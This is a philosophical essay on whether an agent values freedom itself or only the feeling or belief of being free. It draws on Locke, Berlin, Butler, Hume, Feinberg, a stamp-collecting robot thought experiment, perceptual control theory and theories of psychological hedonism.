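# Can an agent value an abstract thing such as freedom for its own sake, or only the signal that accompanies it?

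## Being free, believing one is free, and feeling free

People want some things, such as medicine, only as a means to something else, and want other things for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about what a person can want for its own sake. Some think she can want a condition of the world in this way, such as her being free or a friend being safe. Others think that whatever she seems to want, she ultimately wants something in her own mind, such as the pleasure or relief that normally comes with it. These views are hard to test against each other because the condition and the experience nearly always occur together.

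Suppose a woman named Marta says she values freedom. She grew up in a country where nobody could travel without a permit, and she now lives in one where anybody can. When she buys a train ticket to the border, nobody will stop her from crossing (the state), she believes that nobody will stop her (the belief), and she feels a sort of lightness that she never felt in her old country (the felt signal). "I value freedom" could refer to any of the three, and she has probably never had a reason to say which one she means.

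Asking her may not help much. *What are Emotions?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a conversation its author has had many times. People name something they ultimately want, such as money or status. Asked why, they guess that it will make them feel happy or accomplished. The author then asks whether they just want the feeling, and they say no and give up in annoyance. The author, who wants to make kinetic sculptures but not for the sake of feeling accomplished, doesn't think they are wrong to say no. But they can't say where the questioning went wrong, which takes a few distinctions to explain.

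### When the feeling and the fact come apart

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, John Locke describes a prisoner whose chains are off and whose prison doors are open, but who stays because the night is dark or the weather is bad. Locke considers him perfectly at liberty because he can go or stay as he likes. In the same chapter, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has longed to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. He is not free to leave, but as long as he doesn't try the door, his experience could be the same as if it were unlocked.

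In *Culture and Value*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes the reverse case, in which a man is imprisoned behind an unlocked door because it opens inwards and he never thinks to pull it.

| | Feels free | Does not feel free |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Marta on the train to the border | The man who keeps pushing at an unlocked door that opens inwards |
| Not free | The man who is glad to stay in a room and does not know that the door is locked | The prisoner who has tried the door and found it locked |

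We can tell whether a person values being free or feeling free only from cases where the two differ, which rules out Marta on the train and the prisoner at the locked door. Other things equal, Marta should prefer the position of the man pushing at the unlocked door if she values being free, and the pleasant room with the lock if she values feeling free.

The table leaves out belief, which usually accompanies the feeling but need not. A man who left prison last week may know that he can walk out of his flat and still feel that he can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a smoker driving through town, where nobody prevents her from turning whichever way she likes. She turns left and then right because she is desperate to reach the tobacco shop before it closes, though she knows she will probably miss a train to an appointment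 she cares about. She believes that the other roads are open to her but feels compelled to take this route.

Whether the smoker is free depends on what counts as freedom. In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles, from positive liberty, control over one's own life. The smoker has negative liberty but not positive liberty. Theorists of positive liberty also tend to count fear and ignorance as constraints, so they might move Wittgenstein's man to the bottom row of the table.

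Neither sense equates being free with feeling free. If being free meant that nobody prevents a person from doing what she wants, a slave could become free by wanting less, so defenders of negative liberty usually define freedom as being unprevented from doing whatever one *might* want. On the positive side, John Christman holds that a woman who conforms to her community's doctrines is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform. Such a woman could easily feel free. Some theorists of positive liberty do accept that the contented slave is free, but even they make his freedom depend on what he wants, and a slave who wants nothing that his master forbids might still be miserable. The negative sense gives the clearest cases for Marta's question, since a lock is plainly outside the mind.

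### Wanting something for its own sake

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake. Philosophers of motivation call this an "ultimate desire" or "intrinsic desire". An instrumental value is something an agent values only because it expects that thing to lead to something else it values. The standard example in writing on artificial intelligence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live doesn't depend on a further result in this way.

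Yudkowsky builds the distinction into a very simple model of a decision. The agent has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. A utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a probability function $P$ gives the chance of each outcome $O$ after each action $A$. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

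Suppose a brother assigns utility 1 to "sister lives" and 0 to "sister dies". If she survives with probability 0.9 when she gets penicillin and 0.3 when she doesn't, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the drug. Terminal values are the ones in $U$, and penicillin does not appear there. It matters to him only through $P$. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting it, even though $U$ had not changed.

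A terminal value need not be unconditional, and Yudkowsky gives an example. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would weep and withhold the penicillin, but it doesn't follow that he had only ever valued her life as a means to something else. An outcome in the model is a whole course of events, so this one includes both her survival and the loss of the Earth. If the loss of the Earth subtracts a million from the outcome's utility, her life can still add 1. A terminal value can therefore be small, and other values can outweigh it. In the same way, Marta can value freedom terminally and still accept quarantine in an epidemic.

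A person can value freedom both for its own sake and as a means to something else. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. The same entry describes "realizer" desires, in which the thing wanted is an instance of what the person wants for its own sake, not a cause of it. Marta wants a passport as a means of crossing borders. Her wish that nobody stop her at this particular border is a realizer desire, because crossing it unhindered is part of her freedom.

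People often can't tell whether they value something terminally or instrumentally. In Yudkowsky's example, an opponent of gun control may value freedom for its own sake or for something else it leads to, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to say what valuing something for its own sake consists in. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) gives counterexamples to the obvious answers. One answer is that such valuing is unconditional and doesn't depend on the value of anything else. But people seem to cherish an heirloom partly for its own sake, even though they do so only because it belonged to someone they love. A second answer is that it requires an emotion toward the thing, but a driver who values a car merely as transport can still get angry at it when it breaks down just after a repair. A third is that the thing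 must be irreplaceable. But people want pleasures for their own sake, though one pleasure may do as well as another just like it, and a woman who loses her partner's family ring may need to find that very ring even if she cares about it only for her partner's sake.

For Tenen, the difference lies in the person's reasons. Someone who values a thing for the sake of something else adopts certain reasons *because* she wants the thing to contribute to that other end, while someone who values it for its own sake does not adopt them on that basis. The question about Marta is then whether she counts "nobody could stop me" as a reason only because she wants it to produce the lightness. Tenen draws on older accounts of valuing in general. David Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Michael Smith holds that it is to believe that one has a reason of the right kind, and T. M.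 Scanlon that it is to take oneself to have reasons for certain attitudes and actions. These accounts describe the attitude of valuing, and none of them, as stated, requires that the thing valued be in the valuer's head.

"Intrinsic value" sometimes means value for its own sake and sometimes value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses the case for keeping these apart. The distinction matters for freedom because whether Marta is free depends on guards and laws as well as on her, but this doesn't prevent her from valuing freedom for its own sake.

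### The object of a value, its cause and its evidence

The object of a value is the condition that must actually hold for the value to be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire points out that if Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether owning a cup of tea would satisfy her or only drinking one, and whether it must be soon. There should likewise be a fact (perhaps a blurry one) about whether Marta's value requires that she be free, believe she is free, or feel free.

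Valuing freedom means valuing that people are free, rather than valuing the idea of freedom in one's head. The two are easy to confuse because freedom is an abstract concept. Yudkowsky compares the distinction to the one between snow and the word "snow". A parent who plans to save a son must imagine him alive, which is a mental event, but the parent then picks the action that leads to a living son. To aim at the mental event instead, the parent would have to imagine *imagining* the son alive and rank futures by that. Planning always uses representations, but it doesn't follow that the planner wants the representations.

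Theories that tie desire closely to feeling also distinguish what a person desires from how things seem to her. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. She takes pleasure in the seeming because she can react only to how things appear to her, but she still desires the thing itself.

The object of a value also differs from the value's cause and from the evidence that the value is satisfied. The thrill of Marta's first trip without a permit may have caused her to value freedom, while the open gate and the lightness in her chest are evidence that she is free now. The feeling of freedom could be both cause and evidence without being what she values. Tenen mentions the miner who values a canary as a sign that the air is safe. A canary bred to withstand carbon monoxide would be useless to him because its survival would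 not show that the air is safe.

Feelings can also be evidence about the person. A commenter on *What are Emotions?* suggests that fear of something is a sign that it leads to an outcome one doesn't want. Another commenter thinks that people want both the thing and the emotion, and imagines an operation that would leave someone unable to feel happy about a good outcome that really happened. Most people would probably refuse it. If that is right, finding that Marta values the feeling wouldn't show that she values nothing else.

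A signal is an internal event that normally accompanies the thing an agent values and lets the agent tell that the thing is present. A felt signal is one that the agent consciously experiences. A reward is a signal that strengthens the desires, expectations or behaviour that came before it. An agent need not feel a reward, and it is an open question whether every pleasant feeling acts as one. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that accompanies the valued thing in familiar conditions but may occur without it in others. For example, a live canary in a mine is a proxy for breathable air, but a hardier breed could survive in air that is unsafe for miners.

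A world model is an agent's internal picture of how things are and what its actions would cause. It includes hidden variables, which the agent never senses directly and has to infer from what it does sense. Marta's freedom is one of these. She sees a gate and a bored guard, and infers that nobody will stop her.

### Why it matters which one she values

Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* states the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare as the view that a thing is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. Suppose a man who loves freedom is in Locke's locked room and doesn't know the door is locked. If he wants to be free, the theory implies that his life is going worse than he thinks, even if he never finds out, but this doesn't follow if he only wants to feel free. So we can't use the theory to judge how well his life is going until we settle what his desire is about.

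If people only ever desire their own feelings, then a woman who campaigns for the release of prisoners wants it only as a means to her own relief, and her desire isn't altruistic. Even if she desires the release itself, her desire may not be altruistic. Barrett distinguishes the object of a desire from its "target", the person for whose sake one has it. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Someone could likewise want other people to be free for those people's sake or for her own.

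Respecting someone's values requires knowing whether they value being free or only feeling free. An official who can't or won't lift a travel ban might instead make people feel freer by persuading them that they never wanted to travel. Berlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty, compared this sort of liberation to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. The comparison is unfair if people value only the feeling, because the official has then done them a service. But if they value being free, he has only stopped them from objecting to a ban that is still in place.

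None of this settles whether freedom is valuable, which is a separate question with its own methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes one, which is to keep asking what is good about a thing until the answer no longer appeals to the goodness of something else. G. E. Moore's isolation test is another. It involves imagining the thing existing entirely by itself and judging whether its existence would be good. These methods concern what is worth valuing, and a person can value something worthless for its own sake or fail to value something precious. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods includes freedom, along with pleasure, knowledge, friendship and many others. A psychological hedonist could accept every item on that list, because psychological hedonism is a claim about what people want, namely that they ultimately desire only their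 own pleasure and the absence of their own pain.

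## The argument that an agent can value only what goes on inside it

Psychological hedonism is one form of the broader claim that nobody can value anything outside their own mind. People who hold the broader claim often think it follows from some plain fact about minds, so they see little need for evidence about what people actually want. They commonly cite three such facts, each in a different argument.

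The access argument starts from perception:

1. An agent never meets the outside world directly. It meets only its own percepts, meaning the sights, sounds and feelings that arise in it.
2. An agent can value only what it meets directly.
3. So an agent can value only its own percepts.

The satisfaction argument starts from the experience of getting what one wants:

1. Getting what we want pleases us.
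2. If pleasure always comes with getting what we want, then the pleasure is what we really wanted.
3. So we only ever want pleasure.

The last-cause argument starts from how choices come about:

1. Every choice comes from an evaluation inside the agent, which takes whichever option it evaluates most highly.
2. An agent pursues whatever finally produces its choices.
3. So an agent pursues a high internal evaluation.

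People switch between these arguments in conversation, but their conclusions differ. When Marta walks up to the border, the access argument implies that she values the sight of the open gate, the satisfaction argument that she values the lightness, and the last-cause argument that she values the high rating her brain gives to walking through. At most one of these can be the only thing she values. The first premise of each argument is true or close to true, but there is a problem with the second.

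### A robot that collects stamps

A well-known reply to the access argument is a story about a robot that, when choosing between trinkets, always takes the option that leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it expects to trade them for stamps in the next turn or two. Some philosophers call it a stamp collector, but then discover that it runs on a program that builds a model of the world from only a few sensors, on the robot's eyes and inside its inventory. One of them objects that the program can't be trying to fill the real inventory, because it has no access to it, and so must be trying to raise a stamp counter inside the robot's head.

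This inference assumes that the program has some special access to the counter but not to the stamps. But the counter is a physical pattern in hardware, and the program can affect both it and the inventory only through whatever causal links exist. The philosophers have in effect pictured a homunculus, a little person inside the robot who controls everything within the casing and has to guess about the rest. Without the homunculus, steering the world toward a full inventory is the same sort of task as steering it toward a high number on the counter.

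The philosophers also haven't explained how the robot chooses. They wanted to know how it could pick outcomes with more stamps, and they answered that it picks outcomes with a higher count, which leaves the picking as mysterious as before. It is a bit like explaining why a wall is red by saying that it consists of tiny red atoms. A better explanation goes through the steps. The program uses sense data to build its model, and the model includes an estimate of how many stamps are in the inventory. For each available action $a$, the program predicts how many stamps would be there afterwards. It then outputs the action with the highest prediction:

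$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[\text{stamps in the inventory} \mid a]$$

Somebody could also build the robot that the philosophers imagine. For each action, its program would predict what number a certain place in its memory would hold, and it would output the action with the highest number there:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[\text{number in the counter} \mid a]$$

Both robots do all of their calculating on the inside. They differ in what the prediction is a prediction *of*. In ordinary conditions they would behave identically, because collecting stamps is how the counter goes up. To tell them apart, someone has to offer a choice on which the two predictions disagree:

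| Option | Stamps in the inventory | Number in the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Take one stamp | up by 1 | up by 1 |
| Take no stamp and have the counter raised | no change | up by 10 |

In the story, an experimenter makes this offer and the robot takes the stamp instead. It does the same when the experimenter offers to raise the counter by an astronomically large number, and then to set it to its maximum. A robot that followed the second rule would have accepted all three offers if it understood them.

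The access argument is about what an agent *can* value, so one possible agent that values something outside itself is enough to refute it. Nothing about sensors or models prevents anyone from building the first robot. But the story isn't evidence about people, because its author decided how the robot would choose, and another author could just as easily describe a robot that takes the bribe. We would still have to find out which robot a given person resembles.

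The best defence of the access argument is probably that people have feelings and the robot doesn't. The counter is one more object for the robot's program to model, whereas Marta's lightness seems to be present to her in a way that the guard is not. Even if that's right, it doesn't justify the second premise, because most of the feelings that people act for aren't present to them either. If Marta buys a ticket on Monday for the sake of how she will feel on Friday, she has only a prediction of that feeling, which doesn't exist yet. If people could value only what they meet directly, nobody could plan for future pleasure, and psychological hedonism would be false as well. And if a prediction is enough for her to want Friday's lightness, it's hard to see why it isn't enough for her to want Friday's open gate.

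The same reply works against more radical doubts about knowledge. In *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979) set out a constructivist epistemology, roughly the view that a knower builds its picture of the world rather than copying it from outside. If they are right, Marta constructs her picture of the gate, but she also constructs her picture of her brain and of how she will feel on Friday. Constructivism therefore gives no reason to think she can want the feeling but not the gate.

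### The pleasure of choosing

When the robot turns down the first bribe, the philosophers in the story say that refusing must have had more than ten stamps' worth of "stampyness", which they define as the robot's internal measure of how much an action raises its counter. When it refuses the astronomical bribe, they decide that the stampyness of refusing must depend on the size of what it refuses. When it refuses the maximum, they propose another counter for "micro-stampyness", which the robot receives at the moment it selects an action, before the experimenter has time to change anything.

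People sometimes defend hedonism in the same way. They argue that if someone gives money to a charity, the giving must have been more pleasant than anything else the money could have bought. If a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, she may not live to enjoy the result, so they conclude that the momentary pleasure of choosing to jump must have outweighed everything she stood to lose.

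The problem is that this kind of explanation fits every possible choice. If the mother had stayed on the pavement, a hedonist could say that the micro-pleasure of staying was greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the example of choosing between wrestling training, which the author expects to damage his knees, and staying at home to eat linguine. Whichever he does, a hedonist can describe the motive as pleasure. The entry compares this to Karl Popper's complaint that psychoanalysis was "simply non-testable, irrefutable".

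"Micro-pleasure" might just be a name for whatever made the mother jump. Then it's true by definition that she acted on the greatest micro-pleasure, but she could still have wanted only for the child to live, which is what the hedonist meant to deny. Or micro-pleasure might be a real event that we could in principle detect separately from the choice. Then the hedonist needs evidence both that it occurs and that she jumped *in order to* have it. Even a brain scan that found a burst of pleasure at every decision wouldn't show the second, because the burst could be an effect of deciding to do what she already wanted to do.

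A hedonist who takes the second option has a respectable, testable empirical theory, which must then be judged on the evidence. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, complained that people who hold such views rarely offer any, though a claim about all human motives ought to rest on experiments. He thought the argument from self-deception was the hardest to dismiss. People often hide their motives from themselves, so perhaps someone who thinks she wants others to be free only wants to admire herself. This reasoning contains no logical mistake, but concluding that people always deceive themselves in this way takes a lot of evidence that Feinberg didn't think anyone had. A more recent and more empirical theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Williams, gives up the claim that motivation is always hedonic. It posits two motivational pathways in the brain, one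 hedonic and the other a higher-order "reflective" pathway that psychological hedonism doesn't cover.

Hedonists can also appeal to simplicity, since one motive is simpler than many. But the entry on hedonism points out that the same argument would work for any motive that someone ingenious could read into every action, such as survival or self-improvement. It's also unclear that hedonism is simpler. The robot that maximises its counter has to predict how each action changes the world and then how those changes affect a place in its own memory, so the hypothesis about the counter adds a step. Hume, in *Of Self-love*, made a similar complaint about human motives. He describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death releases her. One could always invent a hidden calculation of self-interest to explain this, but Hume thought it no more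 plausible than explaining the motion of a loaded wagon by tiny wheels and springs like those in a watch.

### Food and the stone

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler gave a famous reply to the satisfaction argument in his eleventh sermon, printed in *Human Nature, and Other Sermons*. He separates self-love from what he calls particular affections. Self-love is a general desire for one's own happiness, and it seeks external things only as a means to that happiness. Particular affections, which include hunger, ambition, revenge and the love of a friend, are for the external things themselves. Butler argues that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they already have an appetite for food and none for stones. In his view, pleasure requires a "prior suitableness between the object and the passion", so a person must first desire something other than the pleasure.

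Butler concludes that a person whose only desire was self-love could not enjoy anything, because happiness consists in satisfying other desires, and she would have none. Feinberg illustrates this with an imaginary man called Jones, who cares nothing for knowledge, nature, art, sport, conversation or other people. Jones has only an overwhelming desire to be happy, and it's hard to think of anything he could do to become happy.

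Butler also distinguishes two ways of considering love of one's neighbour, and the distinction bears directly on Marta's case. As a virtuous principle, he thinks, it is satisfied by the consciousness of *trying* to do the neighbour good, but as a natural affection it is satisfied only by succeeding. A woman who campaigns for a prisoner's release could be conscious of trying even if he never gets out, but if she has the natural affection, only his release will satisfy it.

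A generation later, Hume used a similar example to describe the hedonist's position. On the "selfish" hypothesis, people seek only their own gratification even when they seem most absorbed in schemes for the liberty of mankind. His reply adds a second stage to Butler's. Hunger and thirst aim at eating and drinking. Satisfying them brings pleasure, which can then become the object of a further desire that he calls "secondary and interested". Desires of the mind work the same way. "If I have no vanity, I take no delight in praise," he writes, but a vain man who has enjoyed praise may come to seek the delight too. On Hume's account, Marta could want to travel freely, find that it delighted her, and from then on want both the freedom and the delight, so her wanting the delight would not show that she had never wanted the freedom.

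Both men thought revenge was as good an example as kindness. A man who ruins himself to destroy an enemy isn't looking after his own happiness, and nobody suspects him of pretending to be vengeful to look good. If hatred can be directed at something outside the person who feels it, love presumably can too.

Feinberg identifies several mistakes in the satisfaction argument. Its first premise is false, since people often get what they wanted and feel nothing, or feel worse. We can make it true by letting "satisfaction" mean only that the desired thing comes about, but then the premise is a tautology. Even if pleasure always followed, it wouldn't have to be our purpose. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

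Feinberg also tries to use an example meant to support the argument as evidence against it. In an anecdote that may be apocryphal, Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to pull some piglets out of a slough. When his companion teases him about his theory that all men are selfish, Lincoln answers that he did it for his own peace of mind, which he would have lost by driving on. Feinberg replies that saving the piglets could have given Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about them, so the pleasure was a result of getting something else he wanted.

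This conclusion is a bit hasty, because the squealing might have upset Lincoln in the way that a car alarm upsets someone who wants to sleep and doesn't care about the car. Lincoln says he would have been troubled *all day*, long after the sow was out of earshot. That makes the comparison less plausible, but a hedonist could say that it was simply his nature to be disturbed by such memories. Calling this nature "caring about the pigs" would assume what Feinberg needs to prove.

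Hedonists have a more general reply to Butler, and the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued along the same lines that the stone doesn't refute them. It depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism draws in terms of basic and non-basic desires. The hedonist can accept that Marta desires food, that this desire comes before the pleasure of eating, and that it is a desire for food. But perhaps she has it only because she expects food to please her. The order of events would then be:

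1. She wants pleasure.
2. She believes that eating would give her pleasure, so she wants food.
3. She eats, and is pleased.

Butler's argument shows that the desire for food comes between the beginning and the end of this sequence, but not that nothing came before the desire. His example of the stone doesn't help him either, because the hedonist can explain the difference between food and stones by facts about tongues and stomachs, without appealing to a prior desire.

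Feinberg's account of pleasure partly allows this reply. He distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as the warmth of a bath or the taste of sugar, from the satisfaction of getting what one wanted. Only satisfaction requires a prior desire. If the hedonist says that satisfaction is all anyone ever wants, Feinberg asks what it is the satisfaction *of*. It must be of a desire, and the only desire available is the desire for satisfaction, so the same question arises again, without end. A hedonist who says that people want pleasant sensations avoids this regress, but then has to explain why Christian martyrs went to face the lions and why soldiers at Stalingrad, in Feinberg's example, set themselves alight and threw themselves at tanks, when nobody thinks either group did so for the sensations.

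A hedonist could add that people also act to avoid unpleasant feelings such as guilt and dread, which covers more cases and is harder to rule out. Marta's lightness might be relief from an old fear of border guards. That relief doesn't seem to require that she ever wanted freedom for its own sake, since fear is unpleasant in itself. So Butler and Hume don't refute every form of hedonism, but they do refute the satisfaction argument. Marta could be pleased at the border whether she wanted only to be free or wanted freedom only for the feeling, so her pleasure doesn't show which she wanted.

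### A pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure

The last-cause argument depends on what happens at the moment of choice, not on how anyone feels after getting what they want. At that moment, something in the agent rates one option above the others, and people can often feel this happening. Marta goes on the train journey because the thought of it appeals to her more than the thought of staying at home.

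G. E. Moore, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), found a version of this argument in John Stuart Mill. Mill held that we can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is. Moore replied that Mill had confused "a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure". A pleasant thought pleases the person having it, whatever it is about, while the thought of a pleasure can be painful, for example when the pleasure is lost for good. Even if we always desire what it pleases us to think of, it doesn't follow that we are always thinking of pleasure.

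Moore imagines someone who desires a glass of port. He thinks of drinking it before he drinks, and that idea may please him now. This present pleasure may help to move his hand toward the bottle. If we ask why he wants the port, "because of the pleasure" could refer to this present pleasure or to a future one he expects from drinking. Moore believed that people accept psychological hedonism chiefly because they use the same words for both. Similarly, the idea of crossing the border unhindered pleases Marta, and this may be part of why she goes, but she has the crossing in mind, not the pleasure.

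The distinction also applies to evaluations that nobody feels. The brother with the penicillin compared two expected utilities and acted on the higher one. Suppose he could take a pill that made him assign a value of 1 to every outcome, including his sister's death. If he were pursuing a high number, the pill would be at least as good as the penicillin and much more reliable. But he has to choose using the values he has before taking it, and he ranks the pill no higher than giving her no medicine because it does nothing for her. So he doesn't take it. He uses the numbers to compare outcomes, and a high number isn't itself one of the outcomes he is comparing.

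So the second premise of the last-cause argument is false. An agent pursues what its evaluation ranks options by, which could be the number of stamps, a sister's survival or the agent's own pleasure, and not, in general, whatever produces its choices. The related claim that reward must be a mind's goal because reward trained it is about where the evaluation came from, and needs a separate answer.

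A cruder argument, related to the last-cause argument, starts from the fact that all of my motives are *mine*. Since I always act on my own desires, the argument goes, I always aim to satisfy myself. Butler pointed out that on this way of speaking every action would come from self-love, and we would need new words to distinguish a cool calculation of one's own advantage from an act of friendship that leads to certain ruin. Feinberg adds that it is a tautology that people's motives belong to them, so no factual claim about what those motives aim at can follow from it. An action is selfish because of what it aims at. All voluntary actions come from the agent's own motives, so that origin can't be what makes some of them selfish.

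### Perceptual control theory

The idea that agents pursue their own inner states has a more serious form in perceptual control theory, which William Powers developed in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The theory's central claim, in the summary given by LessWrong's *Perceptual control theory*, is that an organism's behaviour is a means of controlling its perceptions. The mechanism is negative feedback. A control system has a perception $p$ and a reference value $r$ for what the perception should be, and it acts so as to reduce the error:

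$$e = r - p$$

A thermostat is the simplest example. If the reference is 20 degrees and the sensor reads 17, the error is 3 degrees and the heating comes on. When the reading reaches 20, the heating goes off. The thermostat has no information about why the room was cold, and it works equally well whether somebody opened a window or the sun went in.

The theory reverses the usual picture of human behaviour, in which a stimulus causes a response. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a person reducing the light that reaches their eyes. They can do this in several very different ways, including putting on sunglasses, though a person might also wear sunglasses to look cool. Someone who studied only the behaviours could miss that the different ways of reducing the light all control the light intensity the person perceives. On this view, the causes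 of behaviour lie within the organism, and outside events either help the person to control a perception or disturb it.

The perceptions that people control can be very abstract. According to a review of *Behavior*, Powers thought that the same basic architecture repeats at higher levels, including relationships, programs, principles and "system concepts". He guessed that the levels stop at about the ninth, though later work may put the number nearer eleven. The reviewer compares this hierarchy to an onion with layers all the way to the centre and no homunculus inside, so the theory avoids the mistake that the robot's philosophers made.

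A perception of freedom could sit near the top of such a hierarchy. Marta's brain would compute it from many lower perceptions, such as the open gate, the bored guard, what she has read about the law and what happened last time, so it wouldn't be a sensation like brightness. If the result fell below her reference value, she would act to raise it. Depending on the circumstances, she might argue with the guard, write to a newspaper or move to another country. This plausibly explains how one abstract value could produce such different actions.

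The reviewer of Powers's book reports ample neurological evidence for the lower control loops in perceptual control theory but calls the claims about higher levels novel, speculative and contentious. Critics have complained that explanations at those levels often restate common sense in the vocabulary of control engineering, and have asked what observations the theory rules out. This resembles the objection to micro-pleasure, but perceptual control theory can answer it better because it makes a testable prediction. If someone is controlling a perception, pushing it away from its reference value should make them act to bring it back. We can test this quite precisely for the brightness of a light, but we have no comparable way to measure someone's perception of freedom.

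Even if the theory is true at every level, it doesn't follow that Marta wants only to perceive that she is free. A pilot with orders to fly at 10,000 metres does so by keeping the altimeter reading at 10,000. An engineer could truthfully describe him as controlling a reading, but we would still say that he is keeping the plane at 10,000 metres, and that watching the altimeter is how he does it. The two descriptions would conflict only if the engineer's implied that any other way of getting the same reading would suit the pilot as well.

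The argument would suit the thermostat. If someone holds a lighter near the sensor, the heating goes off and stays off while the room freezes, because the thermostat has no other source of information and no way to represent the sensor as wrong. But if the pilot learned that the altimeter had stuck at 10,000, the reading would no longer satisfy him, and he would look for another instrument. Similarly, if Marta came to suspect that the friendly guard had orders to let her through today and arrest her on the way back, she would no longer perceive herself as free, even though the gate would look the same. A perception of freedom that takes in evidence about its own reliability is much harder to fake, and the best way to keep it at its reference value is usually to be free.

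Someone could still, in principle, tamper with Marta's brain so thoroughly that every check came out well. She would then have no error to correct, but this would be true whether she had valued being free or only seeming free, since nobody can act on a loss they can't detect. The two values would differ in how she would choose beforehand if someone described the tampering and offered it to her, as in Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine. To choose, she has to compare futures that she isn't yet perceiving. She might compare them by how free she would be or by how free she would seem to herself, and a control system could use either. The claim that behaviour controls perception doesn't imply that she compares futures by how they would seem to her. Without that added assumption, perceptual control theory isn't a rival to the view that she values freedom.

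Valuing always depends on internal states. Marta can act for freedom only as she pictures it, so if her picture leaves out secret surveillance, she will do nothing about it, however much she values being free. But the state she needs in order to value something isn't thereby the thing she values, though she may still want only the feeling of lightness.

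## Pleasure as the cause of a desire and pleasure as its object

The lightness Marta feels at the border may help explain why she values freedom, even if that feeling isn't what she values. Suppose she enjoyed her first trip without a permit and most of the later ones, and would have stopped caring about travel years ago if she had enjoyed none of them. Then a hedonist would be right that pleasure is a cause of her desire. But she might want to be free because she expects it to please her, or she might want freedom for its own sake, with a desire that has lasted because freedom kept pleasing her.

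Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, gives these possibilities separate names. He starts from Jeremy Bentham's remark that "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which he thinks is ambiguous between two claims:

- Inferential hedonism: for any desire other than the desire for pleasure, a person has it only because she believes that satisfying it will promote her own pleasure.
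- Reinforcement hedonism: a person's ultimate desires, whatever they are about, persist only because they are in fact associated with her own pleasure.

In both claims, "pleasure" is short for pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Inferential hedonism, the familiar kind, is a claim about what people ultimately desire. Reinforcement hedonism is a claim about what keeps a desire going, and it requires no beliefs about pleasure. Garson compares a person's ultimate desires to a population under natural selection. Some are perhaps innate and others acquired, and the ones that bring no pleasure die out. A person could ultimately desire someone else's well-being, as long as this desire was associated with pleasure. Instrumental desires are exempt because they last as long as the person believes the means will serve the end.

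The two claims make different predictions about Marta if her beliefs about pleasure stop matching the pleasure she actually gets:

| What changes | If inferential hedonism is true | If reinforcement hedonism is true and she ultimately desires to be free |
|---|---|---|
| She stops believing that freedom will please her, but it still does | She stops wanting to be free | She still wants to be free |
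| Freedom and the thought of it stop pleasing her, but she still believes that freedom will please her | She wants to be free until she notices | Her desire to be free fades |

### Desires that nobody ever satisfies

An obvious problem for reinforcement hedonism is that people keep some desires all their lives without satisfying them. A celibate monk may want sex until he dies, and someone can want world peace for eighty years and never see it. Garson replies that such people get pleasure from *imagining* the desire satisfied, and that this pleasure sustains the desire just as the pleasure of satisfying it would. George Ainslie has the related idea that fantasy and planning must generate some reward of their own to compete for our attention.

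The same reply applies to revenge. A man can enjoy imagining revenge while knowing he probably wouldn't enjoy taking it. Reinforcement hedonism allows for this, but an inferential hedonist has to find some other pleasure the man expects from the deed, or some pain he expects it to relieve.

But the appeal to imagination makes the theory very hard to test, because most things people want are pleasant to imagine having. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to desire something is to be disposed, when imagining it, to feel pleasure in what one imagines. If he is right, every desire includes this disposition by definition, so finding that the monk enjoys his daydreams wouldn't tell us what sustains his desire. Even if Smithies is wrong, the monk may enjoy the daydreams because he wants sex, rather than the other way round. To find out, we would have to remove the pleasure of imagining,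 leave everything else in place, and see whether the desire faded. It's hard to see how anyone could do this for a desire such as the desire for world peace.

Garson says his view would be undermined if pleasure and the strengthening of desires turned out to have a common cause, with neither contributing to the other. Pleasure would then accompany the strengthening of a desire as thunder accompanies a fire started by lightning. Some people think that signals carried by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, work like this, but Garson doesn't consider the current evidence decisive. If they were right, Marta's desire for freedom might still depend on a reward, but it wouldn't depend on anything she feels.

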